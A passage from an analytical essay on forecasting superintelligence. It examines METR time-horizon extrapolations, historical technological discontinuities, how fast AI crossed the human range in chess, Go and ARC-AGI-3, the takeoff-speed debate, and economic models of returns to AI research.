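The projection assumes that one number is enough to describe a model, that models keep gaining about the same amount each year, and that the conversion formula still holds for tasks hundreds of times longer than those models could do in 2025. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the projection ignores the causes of the trend, any of which might weaken. They also suspect that their scale overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because hardly any model has done well on them yet. The scale is therefore least reliable at its upper end, which forecasts of superintelligence depend on.

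### Whether each doubling is equally hard

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's data by estimating each task's difficulty from which AI systems could do it. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase. About three of the nine doublings of the horizon since GPT-4 fell within the 2-to-30-minute range.

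Nguyen and Fithian's method and METR's give nearly the same results for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated a general ability score for each model, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores nearly matched METR's horizons. The straight line on METR's chart may therefore be a good record of growing ability at software tasks, even where the minutes on its axis are misleading.

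The METR trend is a weaker guide to tasks longer than those tested. Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason to expect it to continue for such tasks. A one-year project might be mostly a series of one-month projects, in which case models that can complete a one-month project could soon complete a one-year one. But progress could be slow if the longer project depends on remembering mistakes made months earlier. This slower case is at least plausible, because GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories.

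A theory of why agents fail at long tasks would help to decide between these cases, but the curve does not provide one. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to mathematics problems and treats the curve only as a convenient summary of the results. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), which reanalyzes METR's records of individual runs, explains that the curve shows how often agents fail at tasks of each length, but not whether the risk of failure rises or falls as an agent works. Inferring this from the curve requires assuming that the start of a long task is like a short task, and this assumption failed in a controlled experiment.

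### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that METR rated them on sixteen factors that make work messy. The average task scored 3.2, and none scored above 8. Automatic scoring also makes agents look better than they are. When METR (2025) gave real software issues to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 38% of its solutions passed the project's tests. METR's staff then read some of the solutions and found none they could have added to the project without changes.

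In November 2026 OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, a larger set of results on work that its researchers had delegated to agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help.

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
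| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent that fails at more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks can still occasionally complete one that would take days, and can still be worth paying for. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers used up to $23,000 of coding-agent computing a day.

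Fitting METR's curve to the four percentages in the table, with the geometric midpoint of each range as the task length, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and two and a quarter hours in October. The October horizon is only about an eighteenth of the working week that METR found for GPT-6 Astra. But the growth between the two dates amounts to a doubling every five months, not much slower than METR's 3.6 months.

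The writer Ramez Naam (2026) thinks the gap between benchmark and real-world horizons discredits the benchmark charts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares horizons at 80% success. Extrapolating from benchmarks, he puts the best models' horizon on September 1 at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times his estimate for work inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his estimate for Google (about 9 minutes). When he compares the same models on benchmarks and real-world work, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

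Naam also argues that OpenAI's real-world horizon is growing much more slowly than the charts predict. The figures in the table support him at 80% success, where the fitted horizon rises only from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. These estimates are rough because they come from extending the curve well below two hours, the length of the shortest tasks in the table.

Naam discusses three objections to his comparison. The index he used to estimate the benchmark horizons may not be the best measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, perhaps because the instructions were wrong or the idea behind an experiment was mistaken, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the possible tasks to succeed at 80% of them all. With β at 0.6, as in the earlier example, this makes the 80% horizon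 five times shorter but the 50% horizon only one and a half times shorter. Impossible tasks might explain why the gap between benchmarks and real work looks so much bigger at 80% than at 50%, but they would still leave a gap of about sevenfold for the same OpenAI models.

The mix of delegated tasks can also change. OpenAI wrote in September that its agents were handling increasingly complex work. If researchers give better agents harder tasks of the same length, success rates will rise more slowly than the agents' abilities.

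Naam is right that a horizon of one working week doesn't mean a manager can hand an agent a week's work and expect it to be finished. His evidence that the charts overstate current ability is stronger than his evidence that they overstate growth. Even a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, which take 18 months at METR's rate. His argument affects long-range forecasts much more if real-world horizons are growing slowly, and the evidence on that currently differs between 50% and 80% success rates.

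### An extrapolation in numbers

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI will be able to do software tasks that take a person a working year, or 2,000 hours. The calculation is:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(2,000 ÷ present horizon in hours)

Starting from METR's figure of 40 hours, the horizon has to grow 50-fold, or 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take 20 months, until July 2028. A different starting point or doubling time would change the date. The calculation assumes that METR's horizon at 80% success is a fifth of its horizon at 50%.

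| Starting point in late 2026 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% success (40 hours) | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
| METR's tasks, 80% success (8 hours) | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
| OpenAI's delegated tasks, 50% success (2¼ hours) | 2029 | 2030 | 2032 |
| OpenAI's delegated tasks, 80% success (12 minutes) | 2030 | 2032 | 2034 |

The dates span six years. Taking the growth from 13 to 16 minutes at face value would give a doubling time of about 19 months and a date of 2047. Errors in the human times matter much less. If METR's horizons were too high by a factor of 2.3, the date would move by only four months at the fastest rate.

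None of these dates is a forecast for superintelligence, because a person can do even a task that takes a year. Under Genewein and colleagues' definition, a superintelligence has to outperform tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. For 10,000 experts, that is 200 million hours. Reaching that length from 40-hour tasks would take about 22 doublings, which gives 2033 if each doubling takes 3.6 months and 2039 if each takes seven.

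METR counts only tasks that can't easily be split into independent parts. In its example, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. Ten thousand experts can work on a problem together only by dividing it up, so their total hours are not a task length in METR's sense.

### The limit of a human scale

A task has a human completion time only if a person can complete it. No person had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture before AI did, for example, so the proof can't be placed on METR's scale. A model that could do every software task people can do would have no 50% horizon either, because its success rate would never fall to 50%. METR would have to call its horizon infinite, though the model might be no better than a good team of engineers. Chess ratings don't have this problem, because programs stronger than any person can be rated by playing one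 another.

Pass-or-fail scoring also hides differences above the human level, because a program that meets the requirements gets the same mark whether it is adequate or better than anything an expert would have written. Ho and colleagues' scale can in principle continue past human ability, but only if people keep writing harder tests and can tell which answers are right.

METR has mostly measured software tasks, and it expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Even a correct forecast of when AI will be able to complete year-long programming projects could therefore give much too early a date for superintelligence.

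Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The project's latest forecasts also extend measures closer to AI research. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate AI's research taste (its skill at choosing what to try), researchers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work, and the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic. Their simple methods give arrival dates between July 2027 and mid-2028 for an AI that could replace a company's whole research staff. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) starts from the speedup that METR reported at Anthropic in November 2026. If that speedup compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year of the report.

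## Whether history points to gradual or sudden progress

Extending a trend gives a good forecast only if progress continues roughly as before. A sudden jump would bring superintelligence earlier than forecast, however good the measurements, and would leave people less time to prepare. Such jumps are rare in the history of technology but do happen, and researchers have long disagreed about whether general AI will cause one.

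### Measuring a jump in years

A discontinuity is a jump in a measure of progress equal to many years of improvement at the earlier rate. AI Impacts, a group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, measures its size by how many years early the new level came.

Suppose the best machine of some kind scored 60 in 2010, and the record had been rising by 3 points a year. In 2014 a new machine scores 120. The gain of 60 points equals 20 years of progress at the old rate, but only four years have passed, so the discontinuity is 16 years.

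The answer depends on the curve one fits. If a forecaster had thought the record was growing by 5% a year, which is also 3 points a year when the record is 60, they would have expected it to double in about 14 years, and the same machine would be only ten years early.

AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer jump large. It calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departs from it.

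### Jumps in 38 technological trends

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) examined inventions that might have caused sudden jumps in progress, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. The researchers found these inventions through their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions. For each invention, they looked for a measure with historical data, such as the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day, and compared each new record with the earlier trend. Across 38 trends, they found ten events that produced large, robust jumps.

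| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
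| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

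Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. This share is much too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends they expected to contain jumps. If those twelve were the only such trends among 500 comparable ones, the true share would be 2.4%. AI Impacts therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound. It also examined some trends for only a short period and may have missed jumps in them, but the bias from searching for jumps is probably larger.

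Even in this selected group, a trend had only about a 1% chance of a large, robust jump in any given decade, but such jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in an average trend. Ignoring them would therefore make a ten-year forecast wrong only occasionally, but by a large amount.

Some of the jumps depended on how progress was measured. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early if one expects ship size to grow exponentially. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and on a curve that better fits their growth, the ship was only 11 or 13 years early. Jumps were also much more common in single features of a product than in its overall performance. Measures of single features, such as ship size, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, counting the less robust ones, while measures closer to a product's main purpose had 0.3. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the previous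 trend in power per unit of weight, but AI Impacts could not show that they clearly produced explosions more cheaply.

Transatlantic flight is an example of how steady progress can cause a sudden jump. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but none could compete with ships for the Atlantic speed record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then aircraft were several times as fast as ships, so the record jumped. Forecasters could have seen this coming by following the range and speed of aircraft, but not by following ships alone.

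A jump can also mark the start of faster progress. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a discontinuity. For instance, after the Fairey Delta 2 set an airspeed record in 1956, the record rose by 129 miles per hour each year, compared with 16 before. This pattern is a quick observation rather than the result of a careful test, but it is a reason not to expect the old rate to return after a jump.

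### No large jump in chess

Only two of the areas that AI Impacts studied were in AI. One was image recognition, where AlexNet was less than ten years ahead of the earlier trend. That trend was based on only two years of contest results, so the finding is weak evidence.

Chess has a much longer record. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard hardware. Between 1984 and 2018, the best program's rating never jumped by as much as ten years of progress at the previous rate. The most noticeable jump, in 2008, was equal to four years of progress. The association had started to use faster computers at about the same time as a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead, and both changes contributed to the jump.

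A jump equal to ten years of average progress is a demanding test of sudden change in chess. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the best program on the Swedish list was rated 1,631 in 1984 and 3,558 by July 2020. That is an average gain of 54 points a year, so a ten-year jump would be about 540 points. A program with that lead over the previous best would be expected to score 96% of the points in a match between them. The Swedish record rules out jumps this large, but not smaller ones that chess players would still find dramatic.

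The series also leaves out Deep Blue, which ran on custom chips. Public attention jumped in 1997, but the programs people could buy kept improving at about the same rate.

### Passing through the human range

Steady progress can still take people by surprise if the gap in ability between an ordinary person and the best one is small. Suppose a program gains 50 points every year, with no sudden jumps. It would need 40 years to cross a human range of 2,000 points but only four to cross a range of 200.

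Chess programs took about 49 years to cross the human range, from beginner to the best player. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) rates the first complete chess program, from 1957, at about 800, the level of a human beginner. The best program's rating passed the best human's in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902 and Kasparov's was 2,851. AI Impacts does not use 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, as the end date because winning one match did not prove that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall. Using that date would still give 40 years.

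*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level, which they had passed by 1987, to the level of the best players, which they reached in 2017. Progress was much quicker at the end. In September 2015 no program had ever beaten a professional in an even game, and six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in Go programs' ranks and predicted that they would pass the best humans in about four years, so this apparent jump came only one year later than he predicted.

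The crossing was shorter for other tasks. AI Impacts (2020) reports that it took about 20 years in the computer game StarCraft, and that photo-labelling programs took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

How long AI takes to cross the range of human ability depends on which people one includes. Chess programs took 49 years, from 1957 to 2006, to get from beginner to champion. At the average rate over that period, getting there from a rating of 2,200, roughly where professional play begins, would have taken only about 15 years. Someone who starts following AI only when it can compete with professionals will therefore see a much faster change than someone who has followed it from the start.

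### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

Recent models have passed through the human range on some general tests in months. The clearest case is the third version of Chollet's ARC benchmark, which the ARC Prize Foundation introduced in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It consists of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells. Players have to work out both the rules and the goal by acting and watching what happens. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them solved completely.

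The score for each level compares the number of actions taken by a person and by the AI:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

An AI that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and a cap prevents the AI from gaining much by being more efficient than people.

ARC Prize now reports scores from two setups. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes during the game. In the adapted setup, which uses features designed by the model's developer, the model also keeps its private reasoning from one move to the next and summarizes the conversation as it grows. The standard setup is better for comparing companies because every model gets the same interface, but the adapted setup is closer to how people use the models.

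The table combines the launch figures with later ones from ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
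| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The 30.2% score from July and the 99.9% score from September come from different setups as well as different models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official software, which discarded its reasoning after every move, and 38.3% when it could keep and summarize that reasoning. The change from March to November is still enormous on the standard setup alone.

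OpenAI also estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The private games used for the scores in the table are harder, so the human average there is probably lower. The best models therefore went from almost complete failure to above the average person in less than six months. Chess programs took up to 27 years to go from beginner to average, since the program rated 1,631 in 1984 was a little better than an average player.

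The comparison with Deep Blue is less direct because the people who took the ARC test were seeing the games for the first time. The scale therefore has no expert benchmark comparable to Kasparov, and a score of 100% means playing about as efficiently as a capable newcomer. GPT-6 Astra did somewhat better than that. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in the adapted setup the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

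The scoring rule makes the rise look more abrupt than it was. Testers stop a model once it has used five times as many actions as a person typically needs. Suppose successive models need eight times as many actions as a person, then four times, then twice, then the same number. Each model is twice as efficient as the one before, but the scores are 0%, 6%, 25% and 100%. In *momom2's shortform*, a critic complains that this makes the score close to a yes-or-no measure of whether a model matches capable humans. The objection is mostly right but slightly overstated, since the scores of 30% and 63% did show models partway there.

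ARC Prize called GPT-6 Astra's result a "step-function change" in what leading models can do. That step can't be expressed in years of earlier progress, because the series was flat at first and a flat trend would never reach a higher score. The series began in March 2026, and *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in May.

Broader measures are more useful here. METR's time horizon was still growing at about the same rate in November, so software ability seems to have grown quickly but steadily while the ARC score jumped. A single benchmark is a narrow measure, like the size of a ship rather than the usefulness of shipping, and AI Impacts found that jumps are common in narrow measures.

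### Arguments that general AI will arrive abruptly

Chess programs had to improve at only one thing, so general AI may not follow the same pattern. Yudkowsky and Hanson debated this in 2008, with Yudkowsky expecting a sudden change and Hanson a gradual one. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, argued for gradual change in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. AI Impacts reviewed many of the arguments for sudden change in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) and found none of them compelling, though it left the question open. One of these arguments, that AI will speed up its own development, describes a feedback loop more than a single jump.

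General intelligence may depend on a simple idea that nobody has found yet. If so, AI systems would stay narrow until somebody found it and become general soon afterward. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things and few of them caused large jumps, so one would need a special reason to think intelligence is different. And if researchers already have the essential idea, the remaining work is mostly adding computing power, which normally grows steadily.

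Hanson thought that a mind is capable because it contains a great many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, and that no single discovery could supply most of them. In 2017, Yudkowsky responded by citing AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero with a fairly simple design. After about three days of playing against itself, it surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky thought Hanson's view would not have led anyone to expect this. Hanson replied that a single board game is weak evidence about systems that must do many kinds of work. Sceptics make the same argument about narrow AI, but Hanson used it to support gradual progress.

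**A threshold of generality.** To replace a person at a job, a machine must be good enough at every part of it. Its weakest ability may hold it back for years while its other abilities become superhuman. When the weakest one improves enough, an extremely capable worker may seem to appear suddenly. AI Impacts gives the example of a self-driving car, which might be far better than people at noticing bicycles by the time it is safe enough to use.

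The usual reply is that people can use a computer's strong abilities before its weak ones improve by doing the weak parts themselves, as drivers did with computer navigation. AI Impacts admits that this does not always work. For example, a human driver cannot use the very fast reactions of a computer that steers badly.

Christiano replied that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the economy, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is also worth a lot of money. AI Impacts makes a related point about guns. If a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 meters per second, manufacturers would spend heavily to reach that speed early, and the first such guns would be so expensive that value for money would not jump, even if bullet speed did.

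Christiano made his view testable by predicting that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky objected that regulation and slow adoption could keep weaker AI systems from having much effect on the economy before a much stronger one arrived. He also thought that people who believe in smooth progress tend to pick, after the fact, whichever measure turned out to be smooth. If he is right about adoption, people will get no warning from economic growth, even if AI itself improves gradually.

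A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has a broadly similar structure, yet only humans build rockets. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that a modest change in a brain can produce an enormous change in its abilities, and that AI may quickly cross the same gap in ability.

AI Impacts and Christiano both reply that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for science or engineering, and that early humans were not so far ahead of other apes at surviving and reproducing. AI developers, however, work directly on making their systems useful, so they should get useful but limited abilities along the way. Hanson emphasizes culture, arguing that once people could pass on what they learned, knowledge accumulated over generations without any further change in the brain.

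Yudkowsky replies that the lack of selection for science strengthens his case. Humans acquired the ability to do physics as a by-product of selection for something else, and a machine trained for one purpose might become general in the same way. Language models partly support his view, because developers trained them to predict text and they also learned to write software. But this ability developed in stages, with many models of intermediate ability coming between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

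### Which arguments the record can test

The limited evidence from the history of narrow AI suggests that a new method does not usually cause a large jump at the task it was designed for. The ratings of chess programs rose steadily through several changes of method, and AlphaGo arrived close to the date forecast by an earlier extrapolation.

This is useful evidence against one form of the missing-ingredient argument. But AlphaZero's main novelty was that the same method could learn several games, and nobody had been tracking that kind of breadth. AI Impacts had heard the claim that AlphaZero was a discontinuity in breadth but did not investigate it. Records of progress on narrow tasks also cannot show whether there is a threshold of generality, because no chess program came close to one. The comparison with chimpanzees relies on a single evolutionary event.

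AI Impacts' appeal to history has also weakened. Its 2018 review called the base rate of large jumps "extremely low" and relied on about five verified jumps of more than ten years' progress. The full investigation found fifteen events that caused robust jumps of at least that size, partly because people later suggested better cases and partly because researchers found jumps where they were not particularly looking for them. The rate is still low, but it no longer justifies dismissing an argument for a jump without examining it.

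Since 2020, there have been repeated measurements of systems that can do many things, which the older record lacked. On the whole, these measurements favor gradual progress. Ho and colleagues' combined scale shows the best models gaining a similar amount each year. METR's time horizon began to grow faster around 2024, but it did not jump to a new level. If the abilities models have today required a missing ingredient, its arrival did not cause a visible jump. A missing ingredient could still cause one in abilities they lack, such as learning from experience over months.

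Individual abilities have nevertheless come sooner than believers in gradual progress expected. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at about 8%, while Yudkowsky said at least 16%. AI did reach that standard in time. Yudkowsky had given this outcome about twice the probability, so someone who had considered the two equally reliable should now favor him by about two to one. However, the question tested how fast AI would improve more than how smoothly, and someone who expected a steeper but smooth trend would have done as well as Yudkowsky.

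Even strong evidence against ten-year jumps would be less reassuring in AI than in shipbuilding, because AI now advances so much in a year. At METR's recent rate, time horizons grow tenfold in a year. A jump equal to two years of progress at that rate would be too small for AI Impacts to count even as moderate, but it would take the best models from tasks that take a person a week to tasks that take a person about two years.

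## AI that improves AI: a feedback the older record lacks

The strongest reason to doubt extrapolation from the history of AI is that AI may speed up its own development. Deep Blue's engineers learned from it, but it could not suggest a better chip or write code, so chess computers improved only as fast as people could improve them. A general system can do AI research. If better AI speeds up research, and faster research produces better AI, progress may keep accelerating. Forecasts based on trends from the years when people did all the work would then predict superintelligence too late.

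Computing has long had a weak form of this feedback, because engineers design new chips with software that runs on old ones. But people still decided what to build, and the historical trend already includes whatever the software contributed.

### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

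The argument has four premises, some of which Good left unstated:

1. People can build a machine that is better than they are at all intellectual work.
2. Designing AI is intellectual work.
3. Somebody will give the machine this work and the resources to do it.
4. As the machines improve, their ability to find improvements grows at least as fast as improvements become harder to find.

Without the last premise, there may be a long series of better machines but no explosion. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better still, and the gain keeps halving. The series never ends, but no machine in it is more than about 21% better than the first.

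The feedback can start before anyone builds Good's machine. Genewein and colleagues think a mild form is probably already under way, because AI models help produce the training data for later ones. AI companies now call the general process recursive self-improvement. The meaning of "intelligence explosion" has shifted a little since Good, whose definition concerned only how intelligent the machines become. Fortune (2026) uses the term for AI systems that rapidly advance beyond people's ability to control them.

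### A model of returns to research

Economists have a simple equation that makes the fourth premise precise. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe productivity across a whole economy, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the efficiency of the software, so doubling A halves the computing needed for the same result. I is the research effort and θ is a constant. λ measures how much progress speeds up when research effort increases. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles the pace. β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as the software improves.

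Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort therefore rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

The ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research, is roughly how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. As the software improves, growth speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

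With β = 1, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(r − 1). If r is 1.2, the factor is 1.15, so each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. If r is 0.8, the factor is 0.87, and each doubling takes 15% longer. The first doubling in the table takes six months.

| r | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 21 months | 10 years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 5 years |
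| 1.2 | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. At r = 1.2, the equation gives infinitely many doublings in less than four years. This is hyperbolic growth. According to Genewein and colleagues, Ray Solomonoff first discussed it in connection with self-improving AI in 1985. They say that in real systems something slows the growth long before it becomes infinite, which produces an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows when this slowdown would happen in AI research.

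A forecaster cannot tell from a smooth past trend which row of the table applies, because as long as people do the research and their number grows by a steady percentage each year, efficiency also settles into steady growth, whether r is 0.8 or 1.2. The forecaster therefore has to compare progress with the effort that went into it.

### Estimates of r from past software

The history of a narrow program, such as a chess program, can show how quickly improvements to one kind of software became harder to find, although it cannot show when superintelligence will arrive.

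The simplest estimate of r divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Erdil and colleagues tried this on Stockfish, a free chess program that its developers have updated constantly since 2013. They measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran each day on a shared testing system. They measured efficiency by converting gains in Stockfish's rating into the extra computing power that would have produced the same gains, with about 99 points equal to one doubling. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and effort by 23%, which gives r ≈ 2.4.

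That method works only if both quantities have settled into steady growth, and Stockfish's had not. Its efficiency jumped in 2020, for example, when developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. Erdil and colleagues fitted the full equation to 255 data points and got an r of only 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. A value of 1 is little more than one standard error away, so the data favor slowing growth without ruling out acceleration.

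The individual exponents were close together, at 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β, so each doubling would take only about 6% longer than the one before. Progress could continue for a long time before anyone noticed the slowdown.

Erdil and colleagues had only one measurement of progress for each of four other kinds of software. They started from a very wide range of possible values for r and narrowed it with Bayes' theorem.

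| Software | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers, which test whether a set of logical conditions can all be true | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming, which finds the best plan within fixed limits | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

All four medians are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. SAT solvers also have a much higher r than computer vision, although their efficiency doubled far more slowly. Fast progress doesn't by itself indicate high returns, because it can come from many new researchers joining a field, as it did in computer vision.

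In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used such estimates to argue that r could well be above 1. If it is, AI that fully automated AI research could set off accelerating progress without new hardware. They use the history of narrow software to support an abrupt break from past trends, the opposite of how forecasters usually use history.

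The answer still depends on the choice of reference class. For the American economy from 1948 to 2014, r is only about 0.25 to 0.3, because productivity grew by 1.4% a year while research effort grew by more than 5%. This figure is weak evidence about AI research, both because a whole economy resembles AI research less than software does and because Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that the research effort in those data had no effect on productivity.

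### Why narrow software may mislead

Developers can test a change to Stockfish by having two versions play thousands of quick games, each of which takes almost no compute, and the result is clear. Testing a new idea for training a general model may require a large training run, and the benchmark scores may still leave doubt about whether the model improved at real work. Returns measured in research where tests take little compute could therefore overstate the returns in research where tests take a lot.

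The figures for research effort are also crude. For the four kinds of software in the table, Erdil and colleagues counted the people who had published papers on each subject. This leaves out anyone who contributed from another field and includes authors whose papers changed nothing. In a young field, the number of specialists may grow much faster than the number of people doing related work, in which case a narrow count will give a lower r than a broad one.

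A more serious omission is the computing power that researchers use for experiments, which grew along with their numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of researchers grew by 20% a year, their computing power by 60% and software efficiency by 30%. Counting only researchers, r is 30 divided by 20, or 1.5. If researchers and computing power matter equally, however, total effort grew by about 40% a year, and r is only 0.75. Including computing power therefore changes the forecast from an explosion to a slowdown.

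The model itself also changes if experiments are a separate input:

I = L^a × C^(1 − a)

L is research labor, C is the computing power for experiments, and a is the relative importance of labor. If labor and computing power matter equally, a is one half. With C fixed, a fourfold increase in AI researchers then only doubles research effort. Effort grows with the square root of A, so progress accelerates only if r is above 2. Of the five kinds of software above, only SAT solvers have a median estimate of r that high.

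The usual reply is that better software lets a company run more experiments on the same chips. If training a model to a given standard takes half as much computing, the company can run twice as many of these experiments, and the threshold falls back to 1. This works as long as small experiments are informative. It works less well if researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones. Davidson points out that many new algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones, which suggests that researchers often have to test at that scale.

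r could also be higher than these estimates, because they count only gains in efficiency, which let a company run more AI researchers. Better software can also produce smarter AI researchers, who choose better experiments. We can't estimate this effect from Stockfish's history, because its developers did not become smarter as Stockfish improved.

### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

The philosopher David Thorstad gives several reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). One is that the hypothesis needs very good evidence, because it requires AI to improve at an accelerating rate through many successive generations, and few things have ever grown like that for long. Genewein and colleagues cite him for the same point, though they still think a period of super-exponential growth is possible in principle.

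Thorstad's argument from diminishing returns relies on Moore's law. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that by 2014, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. If AI researchers face the same problem, each improvement will take much more work than the one before, and the machines' growing ability may not make up for it.

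Ideas did become much harder to find, but these figures imply a very high r. An 18-fold increase in research effort is only about four doublings. Over the same period of a little more than forty years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times, and dividing twenty by four gives r ≈ 5. Diminishing returns alone therefore do not rule out an explosion, which depends on whether the ability to solve problems grows faster than the problems become harder. The figure of 5 is uncertain, because critics have found that the results for Moore's law change a lot with the measure of research effort. Chip factories also take years to build, so this r could not produce a fast explosion by itself.

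Thorstad also uses Thompson and colleagues' finding that chess ratings and weather forecasts improved only steadily while computing power grew exponentially. Intelligence may follow the same pattern.

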